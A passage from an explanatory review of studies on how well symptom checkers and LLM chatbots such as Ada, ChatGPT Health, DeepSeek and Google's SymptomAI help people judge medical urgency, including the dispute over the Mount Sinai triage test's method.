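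Infermedica, the company behind Symptomate, has also added a chat interface. An LLM turns the user's words into standard medical terms, and the advice still comes from the same database and calculations. Over 28 weeks in 2025, users completed 100,533 sessions with the questionnaire and 16,357 with the chat. The chat collected slightly more symptoms and risk factors (a median of 36, compared with 32) but took almost twice as long. Of the people who started the chat, 54% finished, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Users chose the format themselves, so some of these differences may reflect who preferred to chat. In an internal check, about a quarter of the items the LLM extracted from users' messages were wrong, so free text allows some errors that menus prevent.

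A symptom checker can ask the right questions and still give bad advice. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports that the median app chose the right level of care for 55.8% of 45 vignettes in 2020, down slightly from 59.1% five years earlier. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues, 2021) found that apps were on average about as accurate as people without medical training, and only the best apps were more accurate.

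### Ada and ChatGPT in Germany

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, therefore chose Ada Health's app, one of the best. They recruited 600 people in Germany through Prolific, none of them medical professionals. Each person read one of 27 cases and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. The researchers then showed each person advice from either Ada or ChatGPT, chosen at random, and asked them to decide again.

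The cases were real ones that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and they were less tidy than cases that doctors invent. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* describes how the researchers built this kind of collection. It reports that laypeople recognized 34.6% of the self-care cases in the collection, compared with 46.7% of traditional ones, so minor problems apparently look more serious in a patient's own words.

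Participants in the trial saw answers obtained in advance and typed nothing themselves. The researchers had given ChatGPT the whole case and asked how urgent it was. For Ada, three people had entered each case separately, and participants saw the result that most of them got. This design comes close to the experiment that could separate the effects of missing information from those of poor choices in the Oxford conversations.

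The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. The results by type of case explain much of the difference.

| Right decision | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| See a doctor | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
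| Self-care | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All cases | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 |

(These counts follow from the published percentages and the sizes of the groups.)

Ada's users gave 34 more correct answers than before, and 29 of those were for self-care cases. ChatGPT's users gave eight more correct answers for cases that needed a professional and ten fewer for cases that did not. Their average accuracy therefore stayed about the same, but they became more cautious. Of the 50 people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less.

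Both tools may have helped people recognize emergencies, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Only 22 people in each group read an emergency case. About 11 people per group read each case, so there were probably only two emergency cases.

The German participants also started out wanting too much care, whereas people in the Oxford trial tended to choose too little. Before any advice, about 85% of the Germans with a self-care case wanted to see a professional. Cautious advice can correct people who underestimate urgency but doesn't help those who already overestimate it, so the same chatbot could help in one trial and not in the other.

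Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in an earlier test. If participants had always followed its advice, their accuracy would have risen by about 17 points. Their accuracy actually rose by 11 points, about two thirds of the possible gain, whereas GPT-4o's users in the Oxford trial achieved at most a third. People can evidently use a machine's advice about where to seek care, at least when the tool is good and someone else has entered the symptoms.

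Kopka and colleagues also conclude that people often ignored wrong advice, but the counts behind this don't match their other results. They report that 170 Ada users were wrong at first and then received correct advice, although only 141 of the 301 were wrong at first. They also calculate 38 out of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. The overall change in accuracy is better evidence than these figures.

Separately, the researchers asked 24 people to think aloud while using one of the tools themselves. One had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Another liked that Ada gave a number for each possible cause, such as "4 out of 100 people", and chose the most likely one. The participants were friends, relatives and contacts of the interviewers, so they do not represent the public, but their reactions fit the shift toward caution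 in the trial.

### Why ChatGPT's advice did not help

In the German trial, the chatbot's advice was probably a bigger problem than how people used it. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of self-triage and averaged the results by how urgent the cases were.

| Type of case | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
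|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Needs a doctor, but not urgently | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The LLMs correctly classified only about one in nine self-care cases. They scored 94.1% on non-urgent cases, but a program that told everyone to see a doctor would score 100% on those and 0% on the rest. ChatGPT probably advised most people with a self-care case to see a doctor, and they did worse than before because they followed that advice.

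Overall accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs, from 47.3% to 62.4% for groups of laypeople, and from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom checkers. The apps differ in quality, but their scores also depend on how researchers test them. For example, Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another.

In 17 of the 19 studies, at least one part of the method had a high or unclear risk of bias, most often because the cases were invented and clear-cut. None of the LLM studies let patients enter their own symptoms. In their review, Kopka and colleagues neither recommend nor discourage these tools in general, and advise judging each one by its purpose and its users. The averages come from models of about GPT-4's generation or earlier, so they help explain a trial from March 2024 but are of little use for judging current chatbots.

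### What a first answer adds

Kopka and colleagues asked every participant for a decision before and after the advice. The two answers show what people already knew, how many changed their minds and in which direction, which the single answers in the Oxford trial cannot show.

Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, had used the same approach for ordinary web searches. In April 2019, 5,000 American adults each read one of 48 short vignettes, chose a level of care and named up to three possible diagnoses. They then searched the web for an average of 12 minutes and answered again. The share who named the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%, while the share who chose suitably urgent care stayed at about 74%. (Levine and Mehrotra counted only whether people could tell cases that needed care within a day from those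 that could wait, an easier task than choosing among Oxford's five options.)

Half of these people could name the diagnosis before they searched. If the British public is similar, much of the Oxford control group's success at naming conditions may have come from what its members already knew. The chatbot users had this knowledge too, though, so it cannot explain why they did worse than the control group.

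Asking twice also makes a trial more precise, because each person serves as their own comparison. In the American study, 329 people changed from the right level of care to a wrong one, and 311 changed from a wrong one to the right one. The other 4,360 add nothing to the uncertainty about the change, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(329 + 311) / 5,000 ≈ 0.010,

or 1 percentage point. A trial with separate groups would have needed about 30,000 people for the same margin. Likewise, only 50 people in the German ChatGPT group changed their decision, so the margin on the change in accuracy was at most

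1.96 × √50 / 299 ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 points. This rules out an improvement of more than about 4 points for these cases, whereas the Oxford trial, with twice as many responses, could rule out only a benefit of more than about 7 points for GPT-4o.

Asking people the same question before and after they get advice makes a trial more precise, but it can also affect their answers. They may change their answer because they have thought about it for longer, or because they assume they are supposed to. Giving a first answer can also make people less open to advice. In the American study, 85% kept their original diagnosis after searching, and in Germany 83% kept their decision after reading ChatGPT's answer. Someone at home who goes straight to a chatbot has not recorded an answer first, so a before-and-after trial might underestimate the chatbot's influence, whether good or bad.

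Comparing separate groups, as the Oxford trial did, is more practical because it can test whether a chatbot is better than what people would otherwise use. Kopka and colleagues randomly assigned people to Ada or ChatGPT and had both groups answer twice, which showed that Ada helped more. But they had no group that searched the web, so they could not show that Ada is better than the NHS website or its German equivalents.

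### DeepSeek and search engines in China

Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan combined both designs in a trial that assigned people to separate groups and asked each group twice. The trial ran between April and July 2025 with 6,360 adults in mainland China, about five times as many as in the Oxford trial. The researchers do not appear to have published results, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes the design (registration number NCT07250516).

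Each participant read one of 48 short vignettes, listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, and chose between immediate care, seeing a doctor within a day, seeing a doctor within a week, and self-care. They then used either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The format closely follows Levine and Mehrotra's.

Suppose DeepSeek's users improve from 50% to 60% and the search engine's users from 50% to 54%. Part of each improvement could come from people reconsidering their answers, but both groups had the same chance to do that, so the 6-point difference would be a fair estimate of DeepSeek's advantage. If the groups are equal in size, even a comparison of their final answers would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, less than half that of the Oxford trial. Each person judged only one case, so the calculation doesn't have to allow for two final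 answers from the same person.

The trial could settle two other doubts about the Oxford results. Limiting everyone to three diagnoses prevents long lists from inflating the score, if the researchers hold the models to the same limit. Also, 33 experienced doctors judged the same vignettes, as did DeepSeek and two OpenAI models by themselves, so the results could show how far people fall short of both doctors and the models, which Oxford's could not. In the American study, 21 doctors judged the vignettes and chose the right level of care 91.2% of the time.

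However, the rules for excluding answers could favor DeepSeek. The researchers excluded people who spent less than three minutes with a search engine or less than six minutes with DeepSeek. Someone who spent four minutes would count in the search group but not in the DeepSeek group, so the DeepSeek group may have kept fewer hurried participants. A longer minimum makes some sense because an LLM can be slow to reply, but comparing everyone in their assigned group would be safer. The researchers also excluded people who answered "don't know", which is an honest answer from a layperson. The university registered the trial only in November 2025, after it had ended, so the registration cannot show that the researchers set these rules in advance.

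Short vignettes also make it easier to describe a case to the chatbot. Levine and Mehrotra's vignettes had fewer than 50 words. If the Chinese ones are similarly short, participants could copy a whole case into the chat and had few details to forget. A good result for DeepSeek would then show that people can benefit from its answers, but not that patients would describe their own symptoms well enough to get those answers.

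### Finding a service instead of judging a symptom

People did about as well with a chatbot as with a search engine when looking up facts. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use Microsoft Copilot or Google. None had worked in a health profession. They had to find services and benefits for invented people in rural areas, such as a clinic that offers physiotherapy by video, or the rules for a travel allowance.

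Copilot's users scored 68.2% on average and Google's 65.9%. The clearest differences were on two of the eight tasks. With Copilot, 84% of people named the right service for applying for aged care, compared with 58% with Google, and people listed an average of 4.67 of the six criteria for a mobility allowance, compared with 3.43. Google's users more often found a correct helpline number and the right mental health center, but chance could explain both differences.

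Simmich and colleagues did not deduct points for wrong information, and answers from the Copilot group were typically more than twice as long. As with the lists of conditions in the Oxford trial, this scoring could have rewarded people for copying more text, especially on the criteria for the allowance. Participants were more willing to adopt Google than Copilot. Copilot was a compromise, because the paid AI search tools the researchers tried beforehand were substantially more accurate than the free ones.

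These tasks left out much of what went wrong in the Oxford trial. Participants did not have to work out which symptoms mattered, because the scenario already described what the person needed, and they did not have to choose between several plausible diagnoses. With about 50 people per group, the study could have missed sizable differences on individual tasks, but it gives no reason to think people are generally worse at finding information with a chatbot.

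### Medical students with GPT-4o

By far the largest improvement came in a trial of medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students at Marburg University in Germany listed the correct diagnosis first more than twice as often with GPT-4o as without it.

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, points out that lay users have little basis for checking a suggestion, so training probably explains part of the contrast with Oxford. Medical students also seem to benefit more than the public from an ordinary search engine. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, a study from Chiba University in Japan, students' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 76.2% when they used Google. That was three times the American public's gain, though the cases were different.

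But the Marburg students also used the chatbot differently. The researchers gave them a ready-made prompt that asked GPT-4o for five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a brief explanation. Students had to enter the complete case, and redo it if they left something out. This setup prevented missing information and made it easier to choose among the suggestions. The students also spent longer on each case, averaging 505 seconds compared with 287 in the control group, partly because they first attempted it without the chatbot.

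The trial used only three cases, and one of them accounted for much of the difference. It described granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Nobody in the control group put it first, but 85.3% of the students with GPT-4o did.

In another case, GPT-4o made its users less accurate. The patient was a 20-year-old woman who had had symptoms of rheumatoid arthritis for four months. The share of students in the GPT-4o group who gave the correct diagnosis fell from 73.5% before they consulted the chatbot to 52.9% afterward. GPT-4o usually listed juvenile idiopathic arthritis first, although that disease by definition begins before the age of 16. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit and kept their original diagnosis, but users have to suspect there is a limit to ask about it.

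The students also became worse at telling when they were right. Before they used GPT-4o, the more confident they were, the more likely their diagnosis was to be correct. Afterward, their average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 and was no longer clearly related to accuracy.

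## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over its method

The chatbots in these trials were general-purpose products. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which is specifically for health. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judges urgency, and found that it rated about half of the emergencies in their main test as less urgent than they were. A team in Sydney replied that the result depended heavily on how the researchers had asked for the answers.

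### A chatbot with access to medical records

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes ChatGPT Health as a separate space within ChatGPT. Users could connect Apple Health, apps such as MyFitnessPal and, in the United States, their medical records. They could then ask about a test result, prepare for an appointment or compare insurance plans. Connected records could supply some facts that people in the Oxford trial left out, such as long-term illnesses, but not how suddenly a headache began.

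OpenAI says ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But it says more than 260 physicians helped shape the responses, including how urgently they encourage people to see a clinician. OpenAI evaluates the underlying model on HealthBench, its own collection of health conversations, and scores the model's responses against criteria that physicians wrote.

At first, OpenAI admitted only a small group of early users from a waitlist, and people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area were not eligible. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider release to adults in the United States on 23 July. Early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, so ChatGPT can now use the connected information in any conversation. By default, it asks permission first. At the relaunch, free users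 had GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users also had GPT-5.6 Sol.

### 960 answers about 30 cases

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases from 21 medical fields for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Each case had two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They submitted each of the 60 versions 16 times with small changes, which produced 960 answers. Five of the researchers entered the prompts on the ordinary website between 9 and 11 January, starting a new conversation each time.

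ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. Three physicians had independently decided on the right answers using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and either of two neighboring letters for the other half, which included a suspected blood clot in the leg.

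| Right answer | Number of answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | n/a |
| B, doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C, doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D, emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | n/a | 51.6% |

(The table covers the vignettes with a single right letter. For the others, about 96% of the answers were acceptable.)

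ChatGPT Health did worst on the least urgent and the most urgent cases. It told 34.4% of patients who needed only home care to see a doctor when the vignette included measurements, and 95.3% when the vignette left them out. Most people who consult a chatbot have no recent blood tests to report, so the higher figure is probably closer to their experience. It also fits the German trial's finding that ChatGPT's advice made people with minor problems more likely to seek care.

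The headline under-triage rate of 52% represents 33 of 64 answers, all about just two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. After a journal reviewer objected that the test included so few emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 answers about these four.

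With those cases included, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, and more repetitions would not have changed that. The same reviewer pointed out that if most of the variations did not affect the system's answers, the researchers had not really tested it 960 times.

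Some of the coverage made the result sound worse than it was. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that ChatGPT under-triaged more than half of the cases. In the main test, it under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, but only 9% of all answers with a single right letter were under-triaged. Pulse also writes that ChatGPT suggested staying at home or booking a routine appointment in some emergencies, but it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in all 33 that it missed.

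Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) overstates how many people were at risk. It says about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health daily, but that figure counts people asking health questions anywhere in ChatGPT. ChatGPT Health still had few users.

### What the 16 conditions changed

The 16 conditions covered every combination of four details with two settings each. The patient was Black or White, was a man or a woman, and did or did not face a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transportation. In half of the conditions, family or friends played down the symptoms. The researchers expected this reassurance to act as an anchor, a piece of information that pulls later judgments toward it.

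| Detail | Under-triage of cases needing C or D | Changed answers where two letters were acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms played down | 17.9% without, 13.4% with | 3.3% without, 13.3% with |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% without, 14.3% with | 7.1% without, 9.6% with |
| Race | 14.3% White, 17.0% Black | 9.6% White, 7.1% Black |
| Gender | 14.3% men, 17.0% women | 7.5% men, 9.2% women |

(An answer counts as changed if it differs from the answer for the reference patient, a White man with no barrier to care whose symptoms nobody plays down.)

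Only the increase from 3.3% to 13.3% was statistically significant. When either of two letters was defensible, a remark that played down the symptoms made ChatGPT Health more likely to change its answer. But Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that only 21 of the 40 changed answers were less urgent than the original, so the remarks seem to have made the advice less stable but not clearly less urgent.

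The results for race are inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of under-triage runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so Black patients could have had anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged to the reviewers that the result does not demonstrate equal treatment.

They also tested whether ChatGPT Health shows a crisis-line banner when a person mentions suicidal thoughts. The banner was unreliable, appearing in only 41 of 224 answers. For one patient, it appeared every time when the prompt included no test results and never when it included normal ones. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts do not clearly support this, because the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) when the patient had considered a method and 25 of 128 (20%) when the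 patient had not.

### The asthma attack

The patient in the asthma case is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours. The patient has used a rescue inhaler four times, with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen is slightly low, at 93–94%. Peak flow, the fastest rate at which the patient can breathe out, is 320 liters a minute, or 62% of the patient's personal best of 520.

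The most worrying measurement is the slightly high carbon dioxide level in the blood. People who breathe fast during an asthma attack usually get rid of more carbon dioxide than normal, so a raised level suggests they are tiring and no longer moving enough air. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore classified the case as impending respiratory failure, which needs emergency treatment.

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers. In one explanation, it called the carbon dioxide an early sign of poor ventilation, then said that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". In others, it cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. That is a good sign, but it shows only that the patient's breathing has not failed yet. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model was waiting for the emergency to become undeniable. This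 is plausible, but an LLM's explanation may not reveal what determined its choice.

ChatGPT Health gave similar explanations for a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. It recognized "early or mild" ketoacidosis but, in 5 of 16 answers, advised waiting a day or two to see a doctor. In these cases it identified the condition but gave the wrong disposition. Bean and colleagues scored diagnosis and disposition separately.

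ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would not have helped users spot its errors. It averaged 79.3% when the answer was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared once the researchers compared answers about the same vignette. Other chatbots showed a similar pattern in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), where they under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time.

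The version of the asthma case without measurements is more debatable. It omitted the carbon dioxide and oxygen readings that made the case so alarming, but the official answer was still D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 15 of 16 answers. Ramaswamy told NBC News, as quoted in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), that any doctor would send the asthma patient to the emergency room, but a physician who checked the cases for the team in Sydney did not share that view of the asthma pair. One dissenting doctor does not overturn three who worked from guidelines, but 28 of the 33 missed emergencies depend on how the asthma pair is judged.

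### One letter or free text

In the Mount Sinai test, the researchers instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose exactly one letter, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. One of the journal's reviewers thought this unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the format because it made the answers easy to reproduce and left less room for interpretation. They added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

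Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used five other models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Google's Gemini. They wrote 17 scenarios, including an asthma attack and ketoacidosis. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when the message read like a patient's and they could answer in their own words. Two LLMs read each free-text answer and assigned it the letter for the level of care it recommended.

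The format made the greatest difference in the asthma case. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in 4 of 25 attempts, and the two Gemini models did in 6 and 0. In free text, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that forcing a model to choose a letter could make it appear to miss an emergency that it would recognize in ordinary conversation.

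A later version of the paper adds a study that largely reverses this result. The researchers tested six models on Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes, using the version of each that describes the reference patient. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's language without changing the facts, and varied the wording and the answer format separately.

| Wording | Answer | Correct overall | Emergencies under-triaged |
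|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Mount Sinai's | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

(The emergencies are the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes behind Mount Sinai's 52%.)

On these vignettes, forcing the models to choose a letter made them look safer. A patient's wording with a free-text answer, the combination closest to ordinary use, had the highest rate of under-triage, about the same as Mount Sinai's headline figure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves triage and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability". The Mount Sinai researchers had also narrowed their title, which referred to "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" until a reviewer pointed out that they had tested only one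 product.

The free-text answers explain much of the difference. When a patient described the symptoms of ketoacidosis without any measurements, the models typically said it looked like ketoacidosis. They told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The LLM judges had to score the main recommendation, so they usually marked this as C. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 attempts.

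Every free-text answer that the judges marked as under-triage in these emergencies received a C. Across all the vignettes, about 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model had not been given, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single letter cannot represent these conditions and questions. A physician reviewed 23 answers, mostly from the harder cases, and considered 20 safe. The physician also disagreed with Mount Sinai's accepted letters in more than half of the contested cases, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between doctors.

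But conditional advice is safe only if the patient follows it. A patient who checks their glucose and finds it high will go to the hospital, while one who remembers only "get seen today" may call a clinic and wait for an appointment. People in the Oxford trial lost track of correct suggestions, so it would be risky to assume that a patient will act on every "if" in a long reply.

### Format, model and product

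Having to answer with a letter cannot fully explain why ChatGPT Health failed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two other models all 16 of Mount Sinai's prompts for each emergency without measurements, using the original instructions, so the results are directly comparable with ChatGPT Health's.

| Emergency room chosen, out of 16 | Asthma, symptoms only | Ketoacidosis, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
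| ChatGPT Health | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 9 |

All three were given the same words and the same four letters, so the differences must come largely from the models or from how the companies set them up. ChatGPT Health may have had a weaker model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that its exact model is unspecified, but Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded that it ran on GPT-5 mini, a smaller GPT-5 model. Good results from larger models therefore do not show that the product's model could have given better answers.

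The table also doesn't show that ChatGPT Health was generally worse than its competitors, since it did better than Claude Opus on ketoacidosis. For the reference patient alone, it under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, compared with 17% for the six models in the later study, but four answers are far too few to rank it against them.

GPT-5.2's results also show why a result from one prompt can mislead. The model had to choose a letter in both tests, but it chose the emergency room in only 4 of 25 attempts with the Sydney team's account of an asthma attack and in all 16 with Mount Sinai's. The effect of the format therefore depends on the case and its wording. Instructions can also affect scores. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider seriousness and urgency separately, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest score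 in either study, though in a single run.

Mount Sinai's test shows that ChatGPT Health in January 2026 could recommend too little care even when it was given clear signs of a worsening emergency and described some of them correctly. It does not show that the product misses half of all emergencies. In the studies from Sydney, the same models had under-triage rates of 17% or 50% on the same four vignettes, depending on the wording and the answer format. The Sydney researchers never tested ChatGPT Health, so their results are not evidence that it is safe.

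The two teams also disagree about whether errors would be more common in ordinary use. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued during peer review that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real patients give less complete information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients also describe symptoms wrongly, but that a chatbot can ask about what is unclear, so the error rate could be higher or lower. The Oxford conversations support Ramaswamy's side to some extent, because people left out important facts and the chatbots often failed to ask for them. However, those chatbots used older models, and the Mount Sinai prompt made it impossible to tell whether ChatGPT Health would do better.

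### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's objection was similar to the Sydney team's. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company welcomed research on AI in health care but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson said the product is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that OpenAI was still improving it before a wider release. The criticism of the method is fair, though the models that Hua and colleagues tested did not reliably ask the right questions.

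In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Nadkarni said the problem was with complicated cases where time mattered. ChatGPT Health both overestimated and underestimated how long a patient could wait. A follow-up question would help if the model lacked a fact, but in the asthma case with measurements, it already had the warning signs and gave them too little weight.

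Three months later, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing information. Physicians compared responses from several models with responses written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags and failed to ask for necessary context less often than the older models or the physicians who wrote responses. This comparison addresses the criticism more directly than the spokesperson's statement did. But OpenAI does not report how often the model under-triages emergencies, so the result cannot be compared with Mount Sinai's. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions of the product.

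Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which the chatbot may ask questions and receives answers the researchers wrote in advance. It would show whether ChatGPT Health asks the asthma patient about the right things, and whether the answers change its advice. No member of the public would take part, so the test would measure standalone accuracy, as both teams' existing studies do. Measuring assisted accuracy would require a trial like Oxford's, with members of the public describing the asthma attack to ChatGPT Health themselves.

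## Google's studies of chatbots that lead the interview

The chatbots in the Oxford trial mostly answered whatever people asked. In a model-led conversation, the chatbot asks a series of questions before it answers, as a doctor would. This could reveal symptoms that many Oxford participants didn't mention. Google has tried the approach with people who had real health concerns, in its apps and at a clinic in Boston. Its chatbots named possible conditions more accurately when they asked more questions, but none of its studies measured whether people then made better decisions about care.

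### Questions beside the answer

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, an earlier and milder version of the idea. It put an answer in one column and questions about the person's situation in another, so people could read the answer at once and still see what else would help. Participants in the United States tried it and an ordinary chatbot on their own health questions. The ordinary chatbot's first replies contained no questions 90.1% of the time, compared with 4.2% for Wayfinding AI.

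Participants found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation. They also rated it more efficient at getting them an answer, although its conversations tended to be longer. People evidently don't mind a few relevant questions, but their satisfaction doesn't show that the answers were right.

### Five versions of SymptomAI

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy on a much larger scale in *SymptomAI*. They recruited American users of the app for Fitbit, Google's line of fitness trackers, between June 2025 and April 2026. About 40,000 unpaid participants enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model that is now several generations old.

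| Version | How it ran the conversation | When it listed possible conditions |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | Replied as Gemini normally would, but only about health | At no set point |
| Fixed questions | Asked a set list of standard medical questions | At the end |
| Flexible questions | Sought the same information in its own words and skipped what did not apply | At the end |
| Free questioning, running list | Chose its own questions | After every reply |
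| Free questioning, final list | Chose its own questions | At the end |

Doctors learn to ask the standard medical questions about a new complaint: where the symptoms are, when they began, how bad and how frequent they are, what makes them better or worse, and whether the patient has other illnesses or risk factors. All four interviewing versions asked at most two questions at a time. They then summarized what the person had said and listed five possible conditions, each with a one-sentence reason.

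In one conversation, a participant reported an urgent need to urinate, pain in the lower abdomen and cloudy urine. The chatbot asked when this had started, how bad the pain was, and whether the participant had a fever or had experienced similar symptoms before. It then put a urinary tract infection first on its list, which matched the participant's diagnosis from a professional.

Another participant's first message was just "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with several questions at once, but the person answered only "Headache". The chatbot asked another batch of questions, and eventually the person said the fatigue had lasted about a year. The chatbot then offered broad categories of causes, along with advice about sleep and exercise. The participant reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, which affects the thyroid gland, but the doctor who reviewed the chat thought it contained too little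 information to support that.

Breda and colleagues counted a list of conditions as accurate if the first five included the diagnosis the participant reported. By this measure, the four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. This figure fits the reported *P* values only if it is a difference in percentage points, so the user-led version must have been right about 47% of the time and the others about 75%.

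The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The published percentages and *P* values fit a comparison of about 430 interviews with only about 40 user-led conversations. With so few user-led conversations, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the true advantage could be from about 11 to 44 points.

Some of the interviewing versions' advantage may also come from the scoring. They had instructions to name five conditions, while the user-led version had no set number, and some of its conversations ended without any list. As in the Oxford trial, longer lists are more likely to include the right condition. An ordinary chatbot might therefore score higher if instructed to name five conditions, even if it asked no more questions.

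Which questions a chatbot asks seems to matter less. The two versions with standard medical questions were accurate in 77.51% of cases, and the two with free questioning in 72.07%. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (*P* = 0.235), but the margin of error on it is about 8 points, so the standard questions could still be better by as much as 14 points.

Breda and colleagues also surveyed 1,509 people from the general public who had recently received a diagnosis. These people answered written questions about their symptoms, and Gemini listed possible diagnoses based on the answers. A second AI model judged whether the lists matched the actual diagnoses and scored them at 77.7%, compared with 72.6% for all 1,228 Fitbit participants who reported a diagnosis. The two groups had different illnesses, and the survey respondents were describing an illness that a professional had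 already identified, which may have helped. Still, the result suggests that a good form can collect much of the information that a chatbot's interview does.

The researchers then gave the old transcripts to newer Gemini models, which made only slightly better lists. A better model can do little with a finished conversation that lacks the important facts. A newer model might have asked better questions, but replaying old conversations cannot test that.

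### SymptomAI and three family doctors

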